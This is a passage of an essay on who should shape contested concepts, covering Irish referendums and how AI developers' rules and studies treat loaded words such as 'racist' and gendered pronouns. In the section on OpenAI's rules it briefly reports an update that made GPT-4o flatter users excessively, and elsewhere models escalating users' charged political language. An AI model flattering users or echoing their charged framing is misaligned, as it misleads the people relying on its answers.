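James never gave Betty a chance to argue about the phrases he disliked. Reformers might treat people better, and choose better concepts, if they had to defend their proposals in a fair public discussion. This is the main idea behind deliberative democracy. Its best-known defender, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. On a less demanding version for concepts, a change is legitimate if it survives free discussion among the people it affects.

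This standard differs from a count of current usage, because people who listen to one another may change their minds. It also applies to old concepts as well as new ones. English lawyers decided, without hearing from wives, that a husband who forced sex on his wife had not raped her, so their concept of rape failed the standard long before anyone proposed a wider one. Someone who accepts the deliberative view can therefore oppose imposed reforms without defending whatever most people say.

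### Counterpublics

An open discussion can still be unfair, as when the man in Podosky's example tells a woman not to be so sensitive. In *Rethinking the Public Sphere* (1990), the American philosopher Nancy Fraser argued that pretending to be equals in a debate does not make people equal, and that the pretence usually helps those with higher status. If there is only one public discussion, members of subordinated groups also have nowhere to work out among themselves what they want to say.

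Fraser thought such groups need "counterpublics", separate settings where they can develop their own accounts of who they are and what they need. Women in the American feminist movement used its own journals, bookshops, publishers and conferences to work out terms such as "sexism" and "sexual harassment" before introducing them to the wider public. Haslanger adds that members of a counterpublic can also try out new ways of treating one another, and that a group may have to become smaller if some of its members have power over the rest.

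Fraser accepted that some counterpublics are undemocratic, and a counterpublic can also get the facts wrong, as the parents who blame vaccines for autism did. But she saw counterpublics as places where people withdraw from the wider debate and also prepare for it. When the parents start using "vaccine-injured" in public, doctors can answer them. In the wider debate, reformers with good new terms also have to face people who learned the old ones, so a counterpublic improves the reformers' chances but doesn't guarantee success.

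### Losing a vote

Discussion seldom ends in agreement, so people vote and some of them lose. In *Talking to Strangers* (2004), Danielle Allen argues that democracy always asks some citizens to make sacrifices for others, and that the others should acknowledge the sacrifice and take their turn. Much of her book is about race in the United States. In 1957 a white crowd screamed at fifteen-year-old Elizabeth Eckford as she tried to enter a newly desegregated school in Little Rock, Arkansas. By then, Black Americans had borne far more than their share of these sacrifices for generations.

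Someone who loses a vote on what "marriage" means has to live under a law written in terms she rejects. By Allen's standard, losing a fair vote like this is unjust only when people like her keep losing.

### Marriage in 2015 and family in 2024

We can try out these ideas on two Irish referendums. Both concerned Article 41 of the constitution, under which the state pledges to protect marriage, "on which the Family is founded". The article defined neither "marriage" nor "family", so judges had to define both. McDonnell and Howlett (2023), in *Thirty-ninth Amendment of the Constitution (The Family) Bill 2023*, a briefing for members of parliament, describe a 1966 case in which an unmarried father complained that officials had not heard his views before his child's adoption. The Supreme Court ruled that Article 41 protected only families based on marriage, though it accepted that people often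 call unmarried couples and their children a family. Judges also took marriage to require a man and a woman.

Before each referendum, a group made up mostly or entirely of randomly selected citizens discussed the issue. The turnout figures below come from the *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care* (2024) by Ireland's electoral commission, An Coimisiún Toghcháin.

| | Marriage, May 2015 | Family, March 2024 |
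| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | Two people may marry "without distinction as to their sex" | A family may be "founded on marriage or on other durable relationships" |
| Earlier vote by the citizens' body | 79 to 19 for same-sex marriage | 87 to 1 for protecting families beyond marriage |
| Turnout | 61% | 44% |
| Result | 62% Yes | 68% No |

The 2013 convention had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and an independent chairman, according to the Convention on the Constitution's *Amending the Constitution to provide for same-sex marriage* (2013). Over a weekend, the members listened to lawyers, gay rights groups, Catholic bishops and evangelical Christians, and talked in small groups. They also voted by 78 to 17 that the amendment should require parliament to legislate for same-sex marriage rather than merely allow it.

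The 2024 proposal went less directly from assembly to referendum. The Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality had 99 citizens and a chairperson, and no politicians. In April 2021 its members voted to protect "forms of family life beyond the marital family", and a parliamentary committee then suggested similar wording. The government instead chose "durable relationships", a term from European Union law on free movement that neither body had recommended. Another committee agreed to skip its usual scrutiny of the bill, and the referendum took place three months after the government published it. All the parties in parliament except the socially conservative Aontú backed the change (International IDEA 2024). Voters rejected it, and on the same day they rejected, by an even larger margin, a proposal to replace a passage about women's duties in the home.

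### Explanations for the two results

Glennon (2024) argues in *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland* that the marriage referendum concerned one clear issue and came after detailed public discussion, when most people already wanted change. If so, the vote recorded a change of mind more than it caused one.

In 2024 the definition of the family was only one of the subjects covered by the assembly's 45 recommendations, and the government never specified what "durable relationships" would mean in law. Glennon also thinks it was unclear what problem the amendment would solve, since the existing text did not clearly prevent the government from protecting unmarried families. Verfassungsblog's *Rejecting Lip Service or Validating 1930s Family Values?* (2024) argues that the constitution had plainly been an obstacle to same-sex marriage, while the 2024 proposals were more abstract.

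The electoral commission could do little to clarify the phrase. Its booklet paraphrased it as "different types of committed and continuing relationships other than marriage", but had to tell voters that the courts would decide what it meant. The commission's chair, Marie Baker, had interpreted the same term as a Supreme Court judge in 2020, when she wrote that most people would know when their friends were in a durable partnership.

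Many voters evidently wanted more than that. For its *Family & Care Referendums Voter Survey* (2024), Ipsos B&A interviewed 3,557 people as they left polling stations. Of those who had voted No in the family referendum, 27 percent complained of vague or unsatisfactory wording, 17 percent disagreed with the change or saw no need for it, and 16 percent said they lacked information. Only 4 percent said they wanted to protect the concept of the family. An Coimisiún Toghcháin reports different figures, but wording was again the most common objection, with 38 percent of No voters saying that "durable relationships" was poorly defined and 32 percent that the wording was confusing.

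These answers may not represent all No voters. In the exit survey, 57 percent of respondents said they had voted No, compared with 68 percent in the actual result, and Ipsos B&A think No voters were more likely to refuse an interview. Those who refused could have had other reasons for voting No, including some they did not want to give a stranger. Micheál Martin, the deputy prime minister, said there was "no single reason" for the defeat, according to the Jersey Evening Post (2024).

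In an interview published by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, the interviewee blames the government for taking progressive voters for granted and not engaging the affected communities. On the deliberative view, this is a serious failing because an assembly can't discuss a proposal on behalf of people who never hear about the discussion.

### When an assembly and the electorate disagree

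Both the assembly and the electorate can claim to speak for the people. All adult citizens on the register could vote in the referendum, and the constitution gives them the final decision. The assembly's members had no such authority, but they had spent far longer on the subject. Only 37 percent of voters in the exit survey rated their understanding of the issues at 8 or more out of 10. The assembly's votes may show what the public would think if everyone spent as much time on the subject as its members did.

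The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving assemblies the power to decide, because everyone else would then have to defer blindly to people they did not choose. In Ireland, most voters could hardly have deferred to the assembly, since only 47 percent of those surveyed knew there had been one. Among people who voted Yes in the referendum on the family, 57 percent knew, compared with 41 percent of those who voted No.

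A vote of 87 to 1 on a subject that divided the country also needs explaining. Perhaps the members learned things that would have changed other people's minds too. But McDonnell and Howlett quote several organisations' submissions from a paper the members received, and all of those organisations wanted a broader definition of the family. That doesn't prove the members heard no opposing views. If they heard few, though, their vote is weaker evidence that people can discuss the wider concept and still support it than the 2013 vote, before which bishops argued in person against change.

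However, the assembly approved a principle, while the electorate rejected a particular wording. A voter could consistently agree with both decisions, and the survey suggests that quite a few did. The referendum result is therefore poor evidence of what most Irish people mean by "family". It did settle what the constitution says, and the assembly's vote is no reason to ignore it.

The 2024 referendum may have kept a legal concept of family that is narrower than ordinary usage. The Supreme Court noticed the difference in 1966, and the Irish census now counts unmarried couples as families. In 2022, 43 percent of births were outside marriage or civil partnership. Two readings of the democratic constraint can therefore conflict, because a majority of voters can reject a concept that most speakers already use. The winning side in a referendum can also be a minority of the electorate. About 30 percent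 of registered voters voted No in 2024, and about 37 percent voted Yes in 2015.

### Who keeps losing?

Allen's test is hard to apply to Ireland. One Family, an organisation for one-parent families, told the assembly that it had been asking for a wider definition for more than 45 years. Unmarried families lost in court in 1966. The Supreme Court later overruled a judge who had treated a lesbian couple and their child as a family, and unmarried families lost again at the polls in 2024. Religious conservatives could reply that they are the ones who keep losing, since voters have also approved abortion and removed the offence of blasphemy from the constitution.

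Counting defeats will not settle this, because the losses differ in kind. A husband who believes that marriage requires a man and a woman lost the vote in 2015, but his marriage kept all its legal effects. An unmarried mother still lacks constitutional protection for her family. Her loss looks heavier, but he may feel that the state has changed the institution he joined. The campaigner David Quinn made a similar complaint when he called the 2024 proposal a further downgrading of marriage. Deciding whose loss matters more requires some view of what marriage and families are for, and people were voting because they disagreed about that.

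### Contested concepts in the rules

The same problem affects the deliberative standard, which calls for free discussion among the people affected. Only adult citizens can vote in an Irish referendum. A Brazilian woman living with an Irish man and their two children, for example, could not have voted on the amendment, and neither could the children, though it might have given their family constitutional protection. If "affected" means that someone's legal position might change, she had a stronger claim to a vote than most married people. If it also covers people whose understanding of their own marriage might change, almost everyone in Ireland was affected. Supporters of the wider concept of family have reason to prefer the first meaning, and opponents the second. A vote could not settle which meaning to use, because someone would first have to decide who could take part. An AI company that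 asks the public about its rules also has to choose whom to ask.

People can also disagree about whether a discussion is free. Before the 2024 vote, the minister responsible warned publicly funded organisations that they would have to explain themselves if they did not support the amendments. Some would call that intimidation, and others would say that anyone who takes public money should expect such questions. A similar dispute arises over Fraser's counterpublics. A women's group that excludes men restricts discussion in one sense, but its members may speak freely only because men are absent.

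Persuasion is another difficulty. According to Isern-Mas, the framing that social movements use exploits biases in people's judgement. For example, people tend to give more weight to a loss than to an equal gain. In the exit survey, 27 percent of voters wrongly believed that the second amendment would erase women from the constitution, a vivid description of a loss. If a discussion is free only when nobody benefits from framing, probably no real campaign has ever qualified, including the one for same-sex marriage, but a looser standard would let the side with the best slogans win.

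In practice, existing institutions settle these questions using the concepts they already have. They also give the old concept an advantage, because it stays in force whenever a proposal fails. So no democratic procedure can be wholly independent of the status quo.

Some procedures are still much fairer than others. One important difference is whether people who lost, or who had no say, can challenge the rules and reopen the question. Englishwomen had no formal way to do this when Hale's treatise appeared in 1736. Unmarried parents in Ireland can campaign for another referendum with clearer wording, and vote in it if they are citizens.

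## What do AI systems now do with contested words?

An AI system that mirrors uses contested words as most people do. One that leads uses a revised concept before most people do, because its developer or the system itself judges the concept better. Anyone who favours mirroring has to decide which people to mirror. An Irish referendum has a register of voters that shows whose opinions count, but AI systems have nothing similar.

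### Four possible majorities

A developer could have a model mirror the people who wrote its training text, the adults of some country, the people who use the model, or the workers who rate its answers during post-training.

AI systems can most easily mirror the people who wrote their training text, because pretraining already imitates them. Rudolph, Shech and Tamir point out in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering* that developers can make training exercises by hiding words in existing sentences. Because nobody has to label the sentences by hand, developers can use enormous amounts of text, but they have little control over whose habits the model picks up.

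These texts are not representative of the public. OpenAI took part of the training text for its 2020 model GPT-3 from web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to. In a 2016 survey by the Pew Research Center, 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men, and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. People who write more also have more influence on a collection of text. Someone who posts every day has far more influence than someone who never writes, and people who died decades ago still have influence through what they wrote.

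In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put about 1,500 questions from Pew's opinion polls to nine models and found that their answers differed substantially from those of the American public. Compared with models trained only on text, models that developers had adjusted using human ratings gave answers closer to those of liberal, well-educated and richer Americans.

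In a 2025 study of ChatGPT by OpenAI and outside economists, people under 26 sent nearly half of the messages from adults, far more than their share of the adult population. The workers who rate answers are a much smaller group. When OpenAI developed its method of training models on human ratings in 2022, it had about 40 contractors rate answers, most of them English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

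None of these figures measures how a group uses a contested word. But the groups differ so much in age, politics and nationality that they probably would not all apply "racism" or "woman" to the same cases.

### A test of gendered words

*Do language models practice what they preach?* (Watson, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed test of how models treat reformed language. It covers two reforms of English. One replaces gendered job titles and similar nouns, such as "congressman" and "congresswoman", with neutral ones such as "congressperson". The other uses "they" for a single named person.

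For the nouns, the researchers wrote 52 sentences of the form "Casey is a congressperson", each with a neutral, a feminine and a masculine version. For the pronouns, they took 40 sentences from an earlier psychology experiment, such as "Hayden left their computer on". They combined every sentence with 40 names, half gender-neutral and half clearly male or female.

They then measured how probable each model found each version. The score for a sentence is the probability of the neutral word divided by the total for all the versions:

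p(reform) = p(neutral) / [p(neutral) + p(feminine) + p(masculine)]

If a model gives "their" a probability of 2 percent, "her" 3 percent and "his" 5 percent, the score is 2/10, or 20 percent.

In the first experiment, the researchers asked the model for the best word to complete the sentence, and added an instruction about style. Seven of the instructions asked for language with some good quality, such as "correct" or "natural". Others asked the model to sound progressive, liberal or conservative. The rest expressed political attitudes without naming a side, such as by asking the model to use "inclusive" language, avoid misgendering anyone, follow "traditional values" or avoid "overly PC language".

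The researchers tested whether asking a model for "correct" or "natural" language had an effect more like asking it to sound conservative or asking it to sound progressive. Suppose a model scores 10 percent on a sentence when asked for correct language, 8 percent when asked to sound conservative and 30 percent when asked to sound progressive. Its score for correct language is then closer to its conservative score. The researchers made this comparison for every sentence and name, and tested whether each model leaned reliably one way.

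The researchers ran the test on nine models: three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series, three versions of Google's Flan-T5, and three of Meta's Llama models. They tested the GPT models on only 12 of the 52 nouns, because OpenAI withdrew access to the probabilities before they had expanded the list. Two of the Flan-T5 models did not use "they" more often when asked to sound progressive, so the researchers left those two out of the pronoun comparison.

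When asked for good language, the models chose pronouns most like those they chose when asked for conservative language, and they rarely chose "they". The results for nouns were mixed when the instructions named a political side. When the instructions expressed attitudes instead, the results for good language were closer to those for conservative attitudes in almost every comparison, for both nouns and pronouns. Watson and colleagues suggest that nouns and pronouns differ because neutral job titles are more widely accepted. Someone may say "firefighter" without thinking of it as progressive.

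They conclude that advice about correct English can seem neutral and still carry the values of one political group. Linguists call ideas about which language is correct or natural "language ideologies". This use of "ideology" is broader than Haslanger's, since such ideas need not sustain any injustice. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) makes a related point about national varieties of English. It argues that automated systems increasingly affect which forms people accept, and sometimes offer a chance to challenge the dominant ones.

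The result is weaker evidence of political bias than it may seem. An instruction to avoid misgendering anyone is almost an instruction to choose "they", so ordinary correct English was likely to be closer to the conservative side. The researchers note that the conservative result for attitudes is largely due to the high scores the progressive attitudes produced.

More importantly, the researchers did not test people. They compared each model only with itself under different instructions, so the results do not show whether it used "they" more or less than most English speakers would in the same sentences. A model that perfectly mirrored majority usage could produce the same result, if most people who write about somebody called Mary use "she" and regard that as correct.

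### Talking about words and using them

The second experiment tested whether models are consistent by varying how strongly the prompt drew attention to the choice of word. Sometimes the researchers measured the probabilities in a plain sentence, and sometimes they asked the model which word was most likely or best. They also added information to some prompts, for instance that the model should use gender-inclusive language or that Hayden uses they/them pronouns.

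In most cases, the GPT and Llama models chose neutral words more often when the prompt drew attention to language. The table shows roughly how often two of these models would choose "they", "them" or "their" in a plain sentence. These percentages come from converting the coefficients in the study's statistical model, on the usual assumption that the coefficients are log-odds.

| Added information | Llama 3.1 (8B) | GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) |
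| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4% | 5% |
| Use gender-inclusive language | 7% | 75% |
| The person uses they/them pronouns | 80% | 90% |

Without any added information, both models almost always chose "he" or "she". A general request for inclusive language had a large effect only on the GPT model, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions and adjusted using human ratings. Meta had done neither to this version of Llama. So post-training may greatly change how a model responds to a request for reformed language, while hardly changing the words it uses without such a request. Comparing two models that differ in many other ways cannot establish this, but the other two Llama models also responded only slightly to the general request.

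Watson and colleagues worry that this will mislead users. Someone who asks a chatbot about inclusive language may get a sympathetic explanation, then find "he" and "she" in the next letter the chatbot drafts.

### Newer models

The newest model in the study is from July 2024, and the GPT models are from 2022 or earlier. Most had far less of the training that shapes a current chatbot's style, so the results may not hold for the models of 2026.

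*ProText* (2026), a collection of texts for measuring how models assign gender to people, gives examples from newer GPT and Gemini models. Given a post by someone about to marry a woman called Joselyn, a GPT model wrote that a "local resident" had announced "their engagement", without presenting the writer as a man. Gemini likewise used "their" for a customer buying a present for a husband.

These are selected examples, so they do not show how often the models behave this way. They are also easier cases than the earlier ones. English speakers have long used "they" for someone whose gender they don't know, as in "somebody left their umbrella". Many of them still find it strange to use "they" for a named person, the use Watson and colleagues tested. So a model can use "their engagement" and still be mirroring majority usage.

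OpenAI has also tested its models on politically charged language. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test of the GPT-5 models, released in 2025, with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. The models were close to objective when the prompt was neutral or slightly slanted, but moderately biased when it was emotionally charged. This bias included escalating the user's own charged language. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* reports that the company wrote five prompts on each topic, ranging from charged conservative to charged liberal, and found about 30 percent less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models.

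A model that picks up a user's charged words is following one person rather than the majority. It could call a bank's lending rule racist for a user who is angry about the rule, and colour-blind for a user who is angry that people call it racist. OpenAI decided what its test would count as bias, so a low score shows that a model's language is close to what the company considers objective.

### Typical nurses and typical cooks

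A model can apply a word to the right people and still treat some of them as atypical. Rudolph and colleagues distinguish a concept's definition from its prototype, the examples or features people associate with the concept. Most people know that a nurse can be a man, but many imagine a woman when they hear the word.

Models learn these associations from text. When researchers prompted the early model GPT-2, it completed "The man worked as" with "a car salesman" and "The woman worked as" with "a prostitute". Developers have since removed most of this crude output. But Rudolph and colleagues report that in 2023 ChatGPT still tended to take "she" to mean the nurse in a sentence about a nurse and a doctor, even where that made no sense. They think models can therefore help researchers detect bias in people's prototypes, although the training text may not match everyday speech.

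This matters to reformers because revising a definition may not change the prototype. A model might define "rape" to include rape by a husband, but always describe a stranger in an alley when asked for a typical case. A woman whose husband raped her may read that answer and still not recognise what happened to her as rape. Rudolph and colleagues regard deliberate attempts to change such prototypes in a model as a form of conceptual engineering.

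Models can also exaggerate the patterns in their data. Rudolph and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Zhao and others of a system that labels photographs. About 67 percent of the people cooking in its training data were women, but when the system labelled new photographs, it identified about 84 percent of the cooks as women.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose two thirds of the cooks in a system's data are women. If the system is trained only to guess correctly as often as possible, it should guess "woman" whenever a photograph shows a cook too blurred to identify. Hundreds of these reasonable guesses together make it seem that men hardly ever cook.

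Something similar can happen with contested words. Suppose 60 percent of writers use "racism" only for prejudice, while 40 percent also use it for rules like the bank's. A model that reproduced both uses in proportion would call the lending rule racist in some answers and not in others. A model that always followed the more common use would never call it racist, and readers couldn't tell from its answers that 40 percent of writers disagreed. Only the second model would match majority usage in every answer, but the first would better reflect how people use the word overall.

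Zhao and colleagues reduced the exaggeration by constraining the proportions of the system's labels to stay close to those in the training data. So even a developer who only wants a system to reflect its data may have to intervene.

### OpenAI's rules

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. *SpecEval* (2025) notes significant gaps between these documents and what the models do. In one of its examples, an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, which OpenAI's own rules prohibited.

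OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version of October 2025, a model should take an objective point of view unless somebody asks for something else. Several of the rules bear on contested words:

- On controversial topics, the model should avoid subjective terms unless it is quoting or citing someone.
- On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should explain the laws, norms and cultural views without taking a side. But it should say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong.
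- It should give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support".
- Users and developers can ask it to argue from a particular point of view.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action. In a good answer, the model says that critics regard the policy as a form of discrimination, which attributes the contested word to the people who would apply it. The model could treat the lending rule the same way, by explaining that some people call such rules racist because of their effects while others reserve the word for prejudice.

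OpenAI does not specify whose acceptance counts. Most Americans might accept one concept of racism and most sociologists another. People can also agree that something is wrong but disagree about what to call it. A model that condemns genocide still has to decide whether to use the word for a particular massacre, a question on which governments and historians often disagree.

Contested words also appear in the rules themselves. In another example, the question is whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to prevent a nuclear war, and the approved answer is simply "Yes". That is surely right, but "misgender" normally means describing people in a way that conflicts with their gender identity. Someone who thinks that "he" and "she" refer to biological sex might deny that this is a mistake, so answering the question means accepting a contested word.

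OpenAI tells its model not to avoid a topic just because it is controversial, reasoning that refusing "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative". It also writes that an assistant's purpose is to assist humanity, not to shape it.

The company replaced this version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to understand human intentions and values in situations their instructions do not cover. The new version is built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), objectivity is still one of the stronger defaults. People can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer such a request from what it thinks they would like to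 hear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, gives the same account. Under this default, the model should not call the lending rule racist just because the user seems likely to agree.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. He quotes a passage that directly opposes leading, in which OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" would replace people's judgement with its own and risk paternalism. The model may point out things a user would probably want to consider on reflection, but it may not treat its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have made. This resembles Queloz's view that a concept's authority depends on concerns people would endorse after reflection, except that OpenAI leaves the reflecting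 to the user.

Under one new default, the model should follow relevant social norms. This favours mirroring because norms govern words as well as conduct. Norms vary between settings, so a model might need to use the gender-neutral pronoun "hen" with a Swedish student group but not with a Swedish village council.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a new version of its equivalent document, *Claude's constitution*, in January 2026. The document plays a crucial role in training and is the final authority on how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, though Anthropic accepts that Claude will not always live up to it. The main aim, according to *Claude's new constitution*, is for Claude to be a "good, wise, and virtuous agent".

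That makes the meaning of "good" important. Anthropic gives the word no special definition. It says it uses such words with their normal meaning, whatever that is, and leaves open whether ethics turns out to be objective, culturally variable or simply confused. If Haslanger is right that speakers can misunderstand their own words, most people could be wrong about what "good" or "unjust" applies to, so using the normal meaning is not quite the same as following majority usage. *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’* quotes a statement that "our collective moral knowledge is still evolving", which would make little sense if the majority were right by definition.

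*Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* reports that Anthropic wants people across the spectrum to see Claude as fair on political topics. Claude should normally give balanced information on contested questions, keep its opinions on them to itself, and prefer neutral words to loaded ones. In the bank example, this comes close to the plain language that Flanigan and Davis recommend. Claude could say that the rule excludes Black applicants more often than white ones, and leave out "racist" unless the user brings it up.

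Anthropic leaves more room for moral change than OpenAI does. It hopes that if Claude ever understands an ethical question better than people do, Claude will use legitimate argument to help them understand it too. Meanwhile, it wants Claude to keep a strong default towards conventional behaviour. Claude could therefore explain why someone might adopt the structural concept of racism, but using that concept in every answer without saying so would, on balance, go against Anthropic's rules.

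Amanda Askell, the philosopher who leads this work at Anthropic, thinks there is more common ground than disputes suggest. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) quotes her as saying there is "a kind of shared ethics across people and cultures", since people dislike manipulation and like to be respected. This is plausible for broad values but helps less with contested words. Betty and James would both say that people should treat Angeline with respect, but they disagree about whether calling her a transgender woman, rather than a woman, is respectful.

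### The US government's rules

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI", which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", is that models should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", is that models should be nonpartisan tools, and that developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into their answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

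The order also describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a destructive ideology, and lists among its elements the incorporation of concepts such as "transgenderism", "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Systemic racism is close to the structural concept of racism. The order therefore requires neutrality while treating one side's concept as ideological, and it doesn't mention the competing individual concept.

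In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, told agencies how to apply the principles. They had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures, and had to write the principles into contracts for language models. A company that wants to sell a model to an agency must supply information about it and give users a way to report answers that break the principles.

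The order does not forbid anyone to use the structural concept, and a company can ignore the order by giving up federal business. But developers often sell much the same model to the government and the public, so a condition on government contracts could also affect how chatbots speak to the public. For Queloz and Bieber, that would be a reason for concern whichever concept the government preferred.

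### Which rules mirror and which lead?

The differences are easier to see if we apply each rule to a single question, whether the bank's lending rule is racist.

| Rule | What the model would do | Policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: give views attention according to acceptance and evidence | Explain both concepts, perhaps with more space for the more accepted one | Neither, though partly guided by the majority |
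| OpenAI: follow relevant social norms | Use "racist" as people in that setting do | Mirroring, but of a local majority |
| OpenAI: adopt a perspective on request | Use the concept that the user or developer chooses | Neither |
| Anthropic: prefer neutral words | Describe the rule's effects without calling it racist | Neither |
| US order: no built-in ideological judgements | Avoid the structural concept unless the user asks for it | Neither, though it rules out one kind of leading |

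None of these rules directs a model to adopt a revised concept because it is better. The US order could produce the same answers as mirroring majority usage if most people use the individual concept, but it would still apply if most people came to use a different one. Most of the other rules are meant to keep the model from choosing a concept.

That works better when a user asks about the contested word itself than when the word comes up in passing. Someone who asks for a one-paragraph history of the bank, or a translation of a complaint about it, does not want an explanation of two concepts. The model has to use one word or another, and the experiments on pronouns suggest that its training text may influence which one it uses more than its principles do.

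### Asking the public

Developers have also asked people what the rules should be. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to be broadly representative, to help write a constitution for a model. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They produced 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

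Polis groups participants who tend to vote alike, and in this case it found two groups. The organisers kept statements that both groups supported, combined similar ones, and rewrote them as principles. About half of the ideas in these principles overlapped with Anthropic's existing constitution, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity and impartiality.

Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well at language and mathematics and had similar political leanings. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias on a test of stereotypes covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. The company ran this as an experiment and did not give the participants control of its products.

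OpenAI's exercise, which it calls collective alignment, had more direct effects on its rules. In August 2025 it reported asking more than 1,000 people in various countries to rank possible answers to questions on which values differ. Their rankings mostly agreed with what the Model Spec would favour. Where they did not, the company looked for changes that would bring the document closer to people's views, adopting some and postponing or rejecting others. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". According to Constantin, OpenAI is again asking the public where they disagree with the new version of the Model Spec.

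These exercises are better than the consultation in Shields's example, where a manager listens politely and changes nothing. But the company chooses the participants and the questions and decides what to do with the answers, and participants cannot overrule it. By the deliberative standard, just voting on statements is also a limited form of discussion, because participants cannot question one another at length as people did in the Irish assemblies.

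Neither exercise asked people to settle what contested words mean. Two participants could both vote for a principle that a model should never be racist, one thinking of prejudice and the other of structures. Their votes would count as consensus, but the developer still wouldn't know how the model should describe the bank. Keeping only statements that both groups support makes this kind of hidden disagreement more likely, because vague statements are easier to agree on than precise ones. A developer could show people particular cases, including the lending rule, and ask which words a model should use for each, which would reveal any majority view.

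## Is mirroring majority usage neutral?

Suppose a developer did ask people about particular cases and found that most would not call the bank's lending rule racist. It could train its model to speak as they do and tell critics that it had taken no side. Researchers often compare models' answers with public opinion, but Stray, Yang and colleagues point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) that nobody argues that the actual distribution of opinion is neutral. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) defines neutrality as favouring no political viewpoint over others, and argues that no AI system can fully achieve this, although developers can approximate it. Whether mirroring majority usage comes close depends on what neutrality requires.

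### Aim, justification and effect

Political philosophers have long asked whether a government can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, separates several things this could mean:

- **Neutrality of aim:** the government does not adopt a policy in order to make a particular way of life more or less successful.
- **Neutrality of justification:** its fundamental reason for the policy does not involve a judgement about the value of a particular way of life.
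- **Neutrality of effect:** compared with some baseline, the policy does not make one way of life more or less successful than its rivals, unless other policies make up the difference.

The same distinctions apply to a developer's policy on contested words, with rival concepts in place of rival ways of life.

Mirroring majority usage can easily be neutral in aim, since a developer may want people to understand its model and not care which concept of racism prevails. It can also be neutral in justification, depending on the developer's reason. The developer might argue that people will understand the model better if it talks as they do, which relies on no view about racism. But the justification is not neutral if the developer claims that the majority's concept is the correct one. That claim is contested, because Haslanger and others think most speakers can misunderstand their own words.

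Patten doubts that a neutral aim and a neutral justification are enough to make a policy neutral. He imagines legislators who have no opinion about which religion is true, but who make the majority's religion official to raise the state's authority in the eyes of many citizens. Their aim is not to promote the religion for its own sake, and their justification does not depend on its merits, but members of other churches would still say that the state had taken sides. A company that adopts the majority's concept of racism because most of its customers will like it is in much the same position.

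Neutrality of effect has the opposite problem, because almost no policy achieves it. Patten notes that even basic liberties make it harder for dull and unpopular ways of life to survive, since people are free to leave them. A model that never used the word "racist" would also have an effect, probably helping people who think others use the word too much. Whether mirroring is neutral in this sense also depends on the baseline. Mirroring might do little harm to the structural concept compared with a world without chatbots, but a lot compared with one where chatbots always explained both concepts.

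### Equal treatment and equal approval

Patten therefore proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires a government to accommodate rival ways of life equally. In one example, a local authority opens a field to any group that wants to play a team sport. Many people want softball and only a handful want cricket, so the cricketers can never get a proper game together. The authority has still treated both groups equally, because they have the same right to the field. But a government that taxed the goods one way of life needs at 15 percent and the goods a rival needs at 25 percent would treat the two unequally, even if nobody changed their behaviour.

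A defender of mirroring could compare it to the field, because the same rule applies to both concepts of racism and the model would use the structural one if more people did. But a law that made whichever religion was largest the official one would also apply the same rule to every religion. The cricketers may use the field whenever they can find enough players, whereas a model that always follows the majority uses the minority's concept only when somebody asks it to.

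Mirroring majority usage doesn't become neutral just because people in the minority are free to adopt the majority's concept. Patten discusses a similar argument about taxpayers who object to paying for an expensive lacrosse facility and are told that anyone can take up lacrosse and enjoy it. He answers that fairness concerns the aims people actually have, and these taxpayers' aims don't include lacrosse.

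Companies may have a weaker duty to be neutral than governments do. Patten's argument is about institutions that can tax and coerce people. He thinks governments have a general reason to be neutral that does not apply in the same way to individuals, and that other considerations can outweigh that reason even for governments. A company that supplies a large part of what a country reads is somewhere between a government and an individual.

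Stray and colleagues define neutrality by how people react to an answer. They consider only answers that can't be changed to please one side more without pleasing the other less, and call neutral the one that comes closest to equal approval from both sides. To test the definition, they asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. Answers that gave each side a short paragraph did best most often. On average, the two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5 percent, and people's approval was less than 10 percent lower than for answers that argued only for their own side.

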